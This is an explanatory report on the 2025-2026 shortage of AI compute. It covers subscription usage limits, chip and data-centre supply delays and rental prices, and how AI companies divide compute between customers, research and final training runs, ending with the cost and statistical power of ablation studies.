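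Both reasons are plausible. In the forum thread, one subscriber complained that Codex had blocked him for six days after a single working session. He thought the five-hour limit was faulty, but staff found that he had used up his weekly allowance. A five-hour cap would also make sense if a company had trouble meeting demand at peak times. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* shows that Plus still had both limits in November. The Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, had no five-hour limit. If peak load had been OpenAI's only concern, it would have had good reason to cap its heaviest users too.

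### Autumn 2026: errors in the meter

Several of the changes in November had little to do with chips. On 10 November Anthropic gave all its paying subscribers a free reset of their limits, because software faults had deducted too much from some of their allowances, according to Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, it deducted too little from most users' allowances for the new models. After it corrected this in late November, subscribers reached their limits 40% faster with the larger model, Astra, and 25% faster with Sol. The same allowance therefore covered about 29% less work with Astra, not 40% less, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* points out, and 20% less with Sol. OpenAI offered a free reset as compensation, according to Loupia's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2* (2026).

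Some users on Reddit suspected that OpenAI was really short of compute. They had no direct evidence, and OpenAI's explanation is specific enough to be believable, but outsiders can't check it. Subscribers have even less information to judge by since OpenAI decided to merge the separate ChatGPT and Codex allowances from December. A Plus subscriber who asked ChatGPT to analyse a file used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. The new system may be meant to work that way, or this may be another error.

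That month, Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and dropped the five-hour cap for subscribers with verified accounts but kept the weekly limit, according to Menow's *Claude supprime la limite de cinq heures pour certains abonnés*. Verifying an account doesn't reduce the load on the chips, so the condition makes more sense if Anthropic had also been using the cap to deter people from sharing or reselling their accounts, which it had complained about in 2025.

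### Was it safety?

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new Mythos model only to a select group of large firms, giving safety as the reason. Fortune (2026) mentions the decision alongside the outages and peak-hour caps as a possible sign of strain on compute, because Mythos was larger and more expensive to run than earlier models. Both safety and limited compute could have been reasons, and the restriction alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

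Safety does not explain the other limits. Safety restrictions usually depend on who the user is and what they ask for, while most of the limits of 2025 and 2026 depend on how much people use a model and when. The time of day does not change how dangerous a model is, and subscribers who buy credits can continue the same work.

The same Fortune article covers a related suspicion, that Anthropic had quietly made Claude Code worse to save compute. In April, Anthropic published a detailed account of three engineering mistakes that had degraded the product, and it reset everyone's usage limits. This is the company's own account, but it is more concrete than anything its critics had offered.

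### Was it a few heavy users, or the flat fee?

People who resell accounts or plug unofficial software into a subscription can use far more than the provider planned for. Anthropic complained about resellers in 2025 and has since blocked some outside tools. Such use adds to demand, so it is as much a contributor to a compute shortage as an alternative explanation for the limits. If it had been the whole problem, blocking the tools and the resellers would have been enough, but the peak-hour reduction applied to everyone on the free, Pro and Max plans, including people who used only Anthropic's own software.

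Flat-fee pricing is a stronger alternative explanation, because it gives a company reason to cap its heaviest users even if it has chips to spare. The customer who consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of usage was on a $200 plan. Serving those tokens cost Anthropic less than the list price, but even at a tenth of that price, the cost would have been at least $2,000. The weekly limits of 2025 fit this explanation about as well as they fit a chip shortage, and Anthropic's statements gave both reasons.

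The events of spring 2026 fit that explanation much less well. If Anthropic had mainly been worried about unprofitable subscribers, it would have cut the weekly allowance, but it left that unchanged. For two weeks it also gave away extra usage outside peak hours. This makes sense if its chips were fully used in the morning and partly idle later in the day, because work on an idle chip costs little beyond electricity. The outages are also hard to explain by the flat fee, since they affected API customers, who pay for every token.

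But the two explanations are linked. When all the chips are in use, a subscriber's extra request displaces one from a customer who would have paid full price. A shortage therefore makes heavy subscribers much more expensive to keep, and a company that could tolerate their usage when it had spare capacity may decide to limit it when it doesn't.

The caps also bring in money. OpenAI sells some subscribers an instant reset, which restores their five-hour and weekly allowances as soon as they pay, even at the busiest time of day. If its machines had no spare capacity at all, selling resets would only make the service worse. So OpenAI must have room for more requests at least some of the time, and the cap determines which of them it serves at no extra charge.

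### What competition explains

Competition for subscribers mostly explains why limits loosen. The day after Anthropic's peak-hour change, OpenAI reset Codex limits for everyone so that people could try its new plugins. In July, Anthropic dropped its plan to remove Fable 5 from all subscriptions. The Decoder and Willison both attribute the reversal to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder says performed about as well at a third of the cost. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argues that hardly anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

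A company can change its usage limits overnight in response to a rival's offer, but it can't add chips that quickly. If Anthropic was as short of compute as it said, it had to take the capacity for Fable from other uses, and the terms of the July compromise suggest that some of it came from other customers. Pro subscribers lost Fable from their allowance on the day the Claude Code bonus ended. The bonus was temporary, and Anthropic had already extended it at least once, so it may have ended as much because it was due to expire as because of Fable. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would also have to cut back on training.

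## Why can supply not catch up quickly?

Customers can double their use of a model in a few months, but a new data centre usually takes more than a year to build and fill with chips. A company that needs capacity sooner has to outbid others for chips that are already running, or get more output from the chips it has.

### From an order to a working chip

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer. A manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC builds circuits on it layer by layer, which takes roughly three to five months for an advanced design. Meanwhile, memory makers spend about half a year producing high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a common base and tests them, which adds a month or two. These rough figures assume that work on the order starts at once. When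 the plants are full, the order has to wait, and a new plant takes two years or more to build.

The chips also need a data centre, and a large one typically takes one to two years to build. Connecting it to the grid can take longer, because the utility may have to add power lines, substations and generators. Where the grid is crowded, a big new customer can wait several years.

Installation is the quickest step. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install them in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. Chips can also spend time with server makers first, so Epoch AI allows one to two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first use. The market is growing so fast that even this delay means many of the chips sold are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have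 been running with a one-quarter delay, and only 12 million with a two-quarter delay.

Companies can order chips while the building goes up, so the total wait depends on whichever takes longer. If the chips take 8 months and the powered building takes 24, getting the chips in half the time would not shorten the wait.

In April 2026, data-centre buildings and power seem to have been a tighter constraint than chips. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, complained of long build times and said that "the power that’s available through 2026 is already all spoken for", according to Hindustan Times. Chips were also scarce, and Parameter, a finance site, reported that deliveries of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, were running into the middle of the year. But a few months' wait for chips matters much less to a company that has yet to build a place to put them than to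 one that has an empty building with power.

Sites will probably remain the main constraint for the next few years. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 GW of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers that manufacturers are expected to ship. Spread over four years, that is more than 15 GW a year, about eight times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. If chip and memory plants produce less than these forecasts assume, there will be fewer servers to house and chips will be the constraint again.

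### What happened to rental prices

Rents react to a shortage much faster than construction does. The hourly rent for a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months of early 2026, according to an index from the data company Ornn cited by Hindustan Times. CoreWeave had already raised its prices by more than 20% towards the end of 2025, and had begun asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. Customers who commit for longer usually get a discount, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later.

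Older chips also became more expensive to rent. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of H100 contract prices fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, as expected for an ageing chip. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10–2.70. H100s for rent without a contract had been sold out since February.

Rents kept rising for most of the year. By October they were 35% higher than in January for the H100, 120% higher for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 160% higher for the H200 (an H100 with more memory). These figures come from an analysis of Ornn's data by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

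Rental prices fell in November. Parekh reports that Ornn's index had fallen 24% since mid-October for the B300, a faster Blackwell chip. Since early November, it had fallen 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200. These declines reversed only part of the earlier rise, and a B200 or H200 still cost at least twice as much to rent as in January.

The most publicised price cut came from SpaceX, which lowered its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. This is weak evidence of a glut, because SpaceX had been charging far more than others. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites the price tracker Liquid Compute, which put the going rate for a B300 in the United States at $7.19 an hour, down 7% since October. According to CafeF's Vietnamese report *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026),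 analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX was only bringing its price for small customers closer to what large ones already paid.

The same report covers a claim that Anthropic may not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s after the middle of 2027. Neither company has confirmed it. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so even if the claim is true, the loss would equal less than 5% of the million or more H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

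Some of the new supply came from a change in American export rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and operators in Southeast Asia began offering the capacity to others. A Goldman Sachs analyst estimated the China-linked load in the region at 0.5 to 0.75 GW, according to Freedom Bunker. That is up to 40% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but it can be reallocated only once. Chinese buyers lost access to this capacity, and in China the price of a smuggled server with eight B300s rose by nearly half within a few months, to about $3 million.

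Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in late November that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large ones suited to training, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Musk has a commercial interest in saying this, since SpaceX plans to add about 10 GW in 2027 and will need tenants. But the claim is plausible, because chips scattered across Southeast Asia are no substitute for one big cluster.

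By early December 2026, the shortage had eased for customers who wanted a modest number of chips for a short time, but there is little sign that it had eased for the largest AI companies. Rents are also an imperfect measure of the shortage. Freedom Bunker reports a view from a JPMorgan call with an industry expert that high rents may reflect tight credit for small start-ups as much as strong demand. A start-up that can't borrow to buy chips has to rent them.

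### Why companies order too little

Anthropic planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in remarks that the French site Clubic reported in May 2026. Its annualised revenue tripled in the first quarter, which is equivalent to about eightyfold growth a year (3⁴ is 81), according to Epoch AI. Tenfold annual growth is a factor of 1.78 each quarter, so if demand for compute tripled along with revenue, it was about 70% above the plan after three months.

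Ordering enough compute for eightyfold annual growth would have been a much bigger mistake. At that rate, revenue roughly triples each quarter, so Anthropic's annualised revenue would have risen from $30 billion to $270 billion in the two quarters to the end of September. Its actual third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

Buying too many chips can ruin a company, while buying too few usually just slows it down. For example, a company with $10 billion in revenue might expect to grow tenfold and commit to $50 billion of compute for the following year. If revenue grows fivefold instead, compute will take all of it. If revenue grows threefold, the company will owe $20 billion more for compute than it brings in.

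Economists call a simpler version of this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *a* be the profit lost on each unit the seller is short, and *b* the loss on each unit left over. The best order has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of being enough. Suppose a dollar of compute brings in $2 if customers use it and nothing if they don't. Then *a* and *b* are both $1, the probability is one half, and a company that orders the best amount will still run short half the time. If a dollar of compute brings in $4 instead, the best order has a 75% chance of being enough. The formula ignores the risk of bankruptcy, which is a reason to order less.

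A company with spare chips can give them to its researchers or rent them out. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers. This works well when one company has overestimated its own sales. If demand disappoints across the industry, many companies will have chips to rent out at the same time and few customers will want them.

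Contracts can shift this risk but not remove it. After early 2027, Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX can end on 90 days' notice, according to IT之家, so SpaceX bears most of the risk that Anthropic will need less compute. CoreWeave's three-year contracts put the risk on its customers. Futures contracts could spread it more widely by letting buyers and sellers fix a price in advance, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that regulators had not approved any for compute by November. Chipmakers and memory makers face the same risk for longer, because a new factory takes many years to pay for itself.

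### Getting more from the same chips

Better software is the fastest source of new capacity, because a company can install it on chips that are already running. OpenAI reported two large gains of this kind for GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

One saving came mainly from rewriting kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's mathematical operations on the chip. When one kernel writes its result to memory and the next reads it back, the chip wastes time moving data. Engineers can often combine the two kernels so that the result never leaves the processor, or arrange the work so that the chip calculates while it waits for more data. OpenAI says that kernel improvements, many of which GPT-5.6 Sol made itself, cut the total cost of serving its models by 20%. With that saving, the same budget covers 25% more requests.

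The other gain came from speculative decoding. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. The main model keeps the tokens before the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the chip reads the model's weights only once either way.

Suppose the draft model guesses four tokens at a time, and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. The main model then produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. The benefit shrinks in large batches, where the chip has less spare arithmetic capacity. OpenAI improved a draft model it already had, which made token generation more than 15% more efficient. In the example, raising the accuracy from 80% to 87% would have about the same effect.

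If the two gains were independent and applied to all the work, they would together raise output by about 44%. The real figure is probably lower because speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill. Even a 44% gain is only about as much as a fleet that quadruples every year adds in three months. OpenAI has not published the measurements behind either number, so outsiders can't check them. Achieving the gains also took some compute, because Sol ran hundreds of experiments to improve the draft model.

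### Do cheaper tokens relieve the shortage?

When a model becomes cheaper to run, the provider can cut its price, and customers will then use it more. Whether the provider then needs less compute in total depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a provider needs 20% less compute for each token and cuts its price by 20%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the total compute it needs falls by about 11%. If it is 1, the total doesn't change, and if it is 2, the total rises by 25%.

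Nobody has measured this elasticity well. Token prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and use soared while customers' spending grew more slowly, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek article based on Axios reporting. If spending was still growing, the rise in use must have more than offset the lower prices, which would suggest an elasticity above 1. But agents also improved over those months, so use would have grown even at constant prices. Ara Kharazian, chief economist of the payments company Ramp, told Axios that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most and that a fairly cheap model could now do a lot of work. These customers may respond to lower prices partly by saving money.

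Parekh notes that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% after late August while B200 rents rose by 48%. He sees this as early support for the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. The figures show that cheaper tokens had not ended the shortage, but they are poor evidence for the paradox, since prices fell partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A price cut made to win customers does not reduce the compute needed for each token, so all the extra use it attracts adds to demand for compute.

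A provider that is rationing access can raise its usage limits instead of cutting its price. It then serves requests it would otherwise have refused, so more customers get answers while its chips stay as busy as before.

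## How do AI companies divide compute between customers, experiments and final training runs?

In the figures available for OpenAI and Anthropic, serving customers has accounted for between a quarter and a half of compute spending. The rest is R&D compute. At the three companies where outsiders have estimated the cost of final training runs, those runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

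Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $1.8 billion on serving customers and $5 billion on R&D. Only about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the R&D money, went to final training runs, including those for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

The totals come from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw, so they rely on projections for the rest of the year. They list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure is an accounting charge that spreads the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. With a four-year spread, the R&D total would be $7 billion, and final runs would account for about 7% of it. With no spread, the total would be $4 billion and the share about 12%.

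The cost of the final runs is less certain than the totals. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of them, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying these gives a cost of about $130 million at the low end and $1.2 billion at the high end. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the R&D spending.

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference (serving customers), according to Epoch AI. R&D's share was smaller than in 2024, but the total budget was much larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) projects about $9 billion of spending on R&D compute that year, 80% more than in 2024. If half of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing went to inference, inference spending more than quadrupled from 2024.

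### Two Chinese developers open their books

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these disclosures with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs. They used this formula:

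cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the FLOP each chip actually performs in an hour gives the number of chip-hours needed. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the usual estimate for GPT-4, would need about 22 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation on chips with the peak speed of an H100. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $45 million. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and prices of $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost from $24 million to $112 million.

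A company pays for a model's development months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released about a quarter later.

| Company | Period of spending | Models counted, by release date | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
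| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are less precise than they look. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The higher figure would be 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%, but this understates the share for the other models because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

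The estimate of utilisation in reinforcement learning is also weak, because Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive. Z.ai's disclosed spending, on the other hand, covers only computing services bought from others, not the hardware it owns, so its true R&D total is probably higher and the share of final runs lower.

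The finding that final runs take a minority of the money should hold despite these uncertainties. OpenAI's R&D budget was more than twenty times that of either Chinese company, yet the result was similar. But three companies are too few to establish a typical share or to show whether it changes as a company grows.

### What the other R&D money buys

Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation. Final runs keep their chips busy, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If final runs take 10% of the spending and average 35% utilisation, while everything else averages 15% utilisation, final runs perform about 21% of the FLOP, roughly twice their share of the spending.

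The spending figures don't break down the rest. Denain and Wu list experiments at various sizes, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the company never releases. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai have not said how much compute each of these takes. Some open developers have described their trial runs in more detail. A growing part of the total may be inference by AI agents that do research. Experiments are probably a large part of the remainder, but it would be inaccurate to call all of it experimental compute.

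Some of those experiments rediscover what other companies already know. A developer that is behind can read published work, copy a leader's methods or train on the output of a leader's model, a practice called distillation. It should then need fewer experiments and be able to spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai was also behind but doesn't fit, because its share for final runs is close to OpenAI's.

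A shortage of compute for experiments can also limit the size of a final run. Epoch AI argues that this happened with GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. New methods for training reasoning models had made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken many more experiments, each slower and more expensive. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough compute for them, and was short of time because rivals such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

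This is an outside reconstruction, and OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to serve. But if the reconstruction is right, the cost of a final run is a poor guide to the cost of developing a model, since GPT-5's final run was smaller even though the R&D budget nearly doubled.

### The value of the last hour

Suppose the last hour of chip time that a company gives to research is worth $4 to it, and one more hour spent on customers would be worth $6. The company gains $2 by moving the hour. As it moves more, the gain shrinks, because it has already served the customers who pay best and is now cancelling better experiments. It should stop when the last hour is worth the same in both uses. Economists write this as

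V′(customers) = V′(experiments) = V′(final runs)

where V′ is the value of one more hour in each use. The rule equalises the value of the last hour, not the number of hours, so it is consistent with almost any split.

It also predicts the effect of a surge in demand. Suppose a company divides 100,000 chips between customers and research, which includes both experiments and final runs. In each use, the last chip-hour is worth $200,000 divided by the number of chips assigned to that use. The company gives 50,000 chips to each, so the last chip-hour is worth $4 in both. If renting a chip also costs $4 an hour, the company has no reason to rent more or fewer.

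Suppose customer demand doubles, so the last hour for customers is worth $400,000 divided by the number of chips serving them. With the old split, that hour is worth $8 for customers and still $4 for research. New chips may take a year to arrive, so until then the company can only move the ones it has. It moves about 17,000 from research to customers, which makes the last hour worth $6 in both. Research loses a third of its compute, although nothing about the research has changed.

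Once the company can rent more chips at $4 an hour, it does so until the last hour is worth $4 again. Customers then have 100,000 chips and research is back to 50,000, so the surge has delayed research but hasn't permanently reduced it.

Research may even end up with more chips than before, because a better model is worth more to a company with twice as many customers, each of whom may pay for the improvement. If the value of research doubles along with demand, the company eventually gives research 100,000 chips too. In that case research loses nothing even in the short run, because both uses have become more valuable by the same factor, so the best split of the original 100,000 chips is still half and half.

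Higher revenue also helps a company pay for the extra chips, either directly or by attracting investment. This matters most for a company that is short of cash. Anthropic's immediate problem was finding chips rather than paying for them. It had $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

In practice, companies can follow the rule only roughly. They can measure what customers pay for an hour of compute within weeks, but the value of an experiment may not be clear for a year, if ever. A manager who relies on what can be measured will tend to give customers too much compute, while one who expects the next model to transform the business may give them too little. Chips are also hard to reassign in small amounts. Taking a tenth of the chips from a final run can disrupt the whole job, whereas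 a company can postpone a tenth of its small experiments and let the others continue. When customer demand surges, companies therefore probably cut experiments first.

### Cases of compute changing hands

SpaceX has publicly applied something like this rule by renting chips to Anthropic that SpaceX's own researchers could have used. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's AI division used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Colossus 1, all of which SpaceX rented to Anthropic, has about half that many. SpaceX was also adding chips at Colossus II at the time, so its researchers did not necessarily lose half their compute.

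SpaceX has since rented capacity to Google as well. Anthropic's payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered everything it had promised, which Tom's Hardware reported was expected in December 2026. From early 2027, SpaceX can cancel on 90 days' notice and use the chips itself.

The evidence from OpenAI is more anecdotal. Sam Altman warned of late releases during the surge in image generation in 2025, which suggests that the surge diverted resources from development, though not necessarily chips. The closure of Sora in 2026 shifted compute more to other customers than to research. OpenAI did not say how many chips it moved in either case.

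Anthropic's accounts are more informative, although their figures are in money, not chips. Tom's Hardware used the company's prospectus to estimate how the split changed over a year in which revenue rose 14-fold.

| Use of Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
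| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Research's share rose, whereas it should have fallen if customers had been taking compute from research. About 70% of the additional spending went to research, training and internal use. If Anthropic had kept the share for paying customers at 44%, it would have spent $3.9 billion on them in the first half of 2026 instead of $2.4 billion. At the same cost per answer, customers could have had about 65% more usage.

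One possible reason is that Anthropic expects a great deal from its research. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Another possible reason is that more efficient models and busier chips let Anthropic serve many more customers without giving them a larger share of the compute.

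OpenAI's split moved the other way between 2024 and 2025, away from research. It has around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing, so its serving costs can rise quickly without much new revenue. But the two comparisons cover different periods, and OpenAI may have shifted back towards research since. It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but that total doesn't show how the company divides it.

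Half-yearly totals can also obscure short transfers. Anthropic may have taken chips from research on busy mornings in March 2026 and returned them at night, which would barely change the table. The company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

A company that doesn't want to take chips from research can rent more at short notice, if any are available. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That was about half of its total bill for compute and infrastructure that quarter, which was nearly $10 billion (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic named the short-term spending as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million.

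The purchase gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic valued its research. If its least valuable experiments had been worth less than the price of short-term compute, the company could have saved money by cancelling them and renting less. It evidently thought either that these experiments were worth at least that price or that the chips running them were unsuitable for the work it needed to add. Anthropic could be wrong about the value of its experiments, and it had more than $130 billion in reserve, so it could afford such a mistake.

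## How does scarce compute slow an ablation study?

Many of the small experiments that companies probably cut first are ablations, which change or remove one component of a model or its training to measure that component's effect. Researchers need them because intuition about language models is unreliable. For example, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and trains some of its own, reports that training on scientific papers often doesn't improve a model and can hurt small ones, even though it sounds like an obvious way to make a model better.

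### How a study works

The team starts from a baseline, usually a design that someone has already trained successfully. It then lists changes that might help, such as a new mix of training data, and trains one version of the model for each change, keeping everything else the same.

Two runs of identical code give different results, because training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. To tell a real improvement from luck, the team trains each version with several seeds and compares the averages. It looks at benchmark scores as well as the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, because loss alone can mislead. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict, but the model isn't necessarily more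 capable.

The team keeps the changes that helped and tests them again on a larger model, since a gain at a small size may not carry over. Hugging Face recommends adding each successful change to the baseline before testing the next one. Each test then has to wait for the previous one to finish, so a slow experiment delays everything that depends on it.

### What a study costs

For each token of training text, the model does about two FLOP per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

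training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 84 chip-hours.

Suppose a team tests nine changes against a baseline, training each of the ten versions with three seeds. It then trains the baseline and the four most promising changes once each at 7 billion parameters. The last row of the table is a single run at 70 billion parameters, included for comparison.

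| Model and data | Runs | Chip-hours per run | Total chip-hours | Time on 512 chips | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 30 | 84 | 2,500 | 5 hours | 40 hours |
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 5 | 4,130 | 20,600 | 40 hours | 13 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 | 413,000 | 413,000 | 34 days | 9 months |

Without the 70-billion-parameter run, the study takes about 45 hours on 512 chips or 15 days on 64. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $46,000. The 70-billion-parameter run would cost nearly 18 times as much as the rest of the study. All these models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so a model with ten times the parameters is trained on ten times the text and costs a hundred times as much to train.

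In real studies too, a few large models can use more compute than thousands of small ones. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, trained about 7,200 models of 100 million parameters or fewer, which took around 6,600 chip-hours in total. Its ten models with 4 billion parameters took 17,000 chip-hours.

The 40% figure is also optimistic for small runs. Hugging Face's standard ablation trains a model of about 1.2 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half on eight H100s. That is roughly 30% utilisation. At that rate, the study in the table would take 60 hours on 512 chips and 20 days on 64.

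A team that began each study as soon as the last one ended could complete about 190 a year on 512 chips and 24 on 64, using the original 40%. But people need time to analyse the results and write the code for the next study. If that takes a week, the totals fall to 41 and 17, so eight times as many chips make the team only about two and a half times as fast.

### What researchers give up when chips are short

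A team that can't wait 15 days has to make the study smaller. Training the 1-billion-parameter models with one seed instead of three saves only 1,700 chip-hours, or 7% of the total, while dropping two of the five 7-billion-parameter runs saves 36%. A shortage therefore gives teams the most reason to cut the larger runs, which few teams have enough compute to repeat.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of model design, used three seeds at only one size because repeating every version at every size was "computationally prohibitive". *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained each version once "due to compute constraints" and then repeated its most important comparison with three seeds. The main gains appeared every time, but the effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have made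 the method look harmful or helpful.

How small an effect a study can find depends on the noise and the number of seeds. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the loss between runs that differ only in their seed, and let *n* be the number of seeds for each version. Then

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

The square root comes from comparing two noisy averages. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size.

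In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), *s* was about 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters. With three seeds, the detectable difference is about 0.019. Halving it to 0.009 takes twelve seeds, because the difference shrinks with the square root of *n*. In the example study, the 1-billion-parameter stage would grow from 30 runs to 120 and use about 10,100 chip-hours. Running twelve seeds for each of the five versions at 7 billion parameters would use about 248,000 chip-hours.

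The noise differs between setups, so a team can't borrow someone else's figure. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* confirmed a difference of 0.015 with three seeds, which implies that the noise, *s*, was only about 0.003. If *s* had been 0.008, the study would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing the difference.

Three runs are also too few for a good estimate of *s*, so the true detectable difference is larger than the formula implies. A team can get a better estimate by pooling the spread across all its versions. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) did this for five tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. For its overall comparisons, it counted a difference only if it was at least about twice the standard deviation expected between two runs.

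Small improvements are the easiest to miss. If a change lowers the loss by 0.005, a study with three seeds and noise of 0.008 has only about an 11% chance of detecting it. Four such changes would lower the loss by 0.02 if their gains add up, but a team with few chips would probably discard most of them. A company with more compute could find them by running more seeds.

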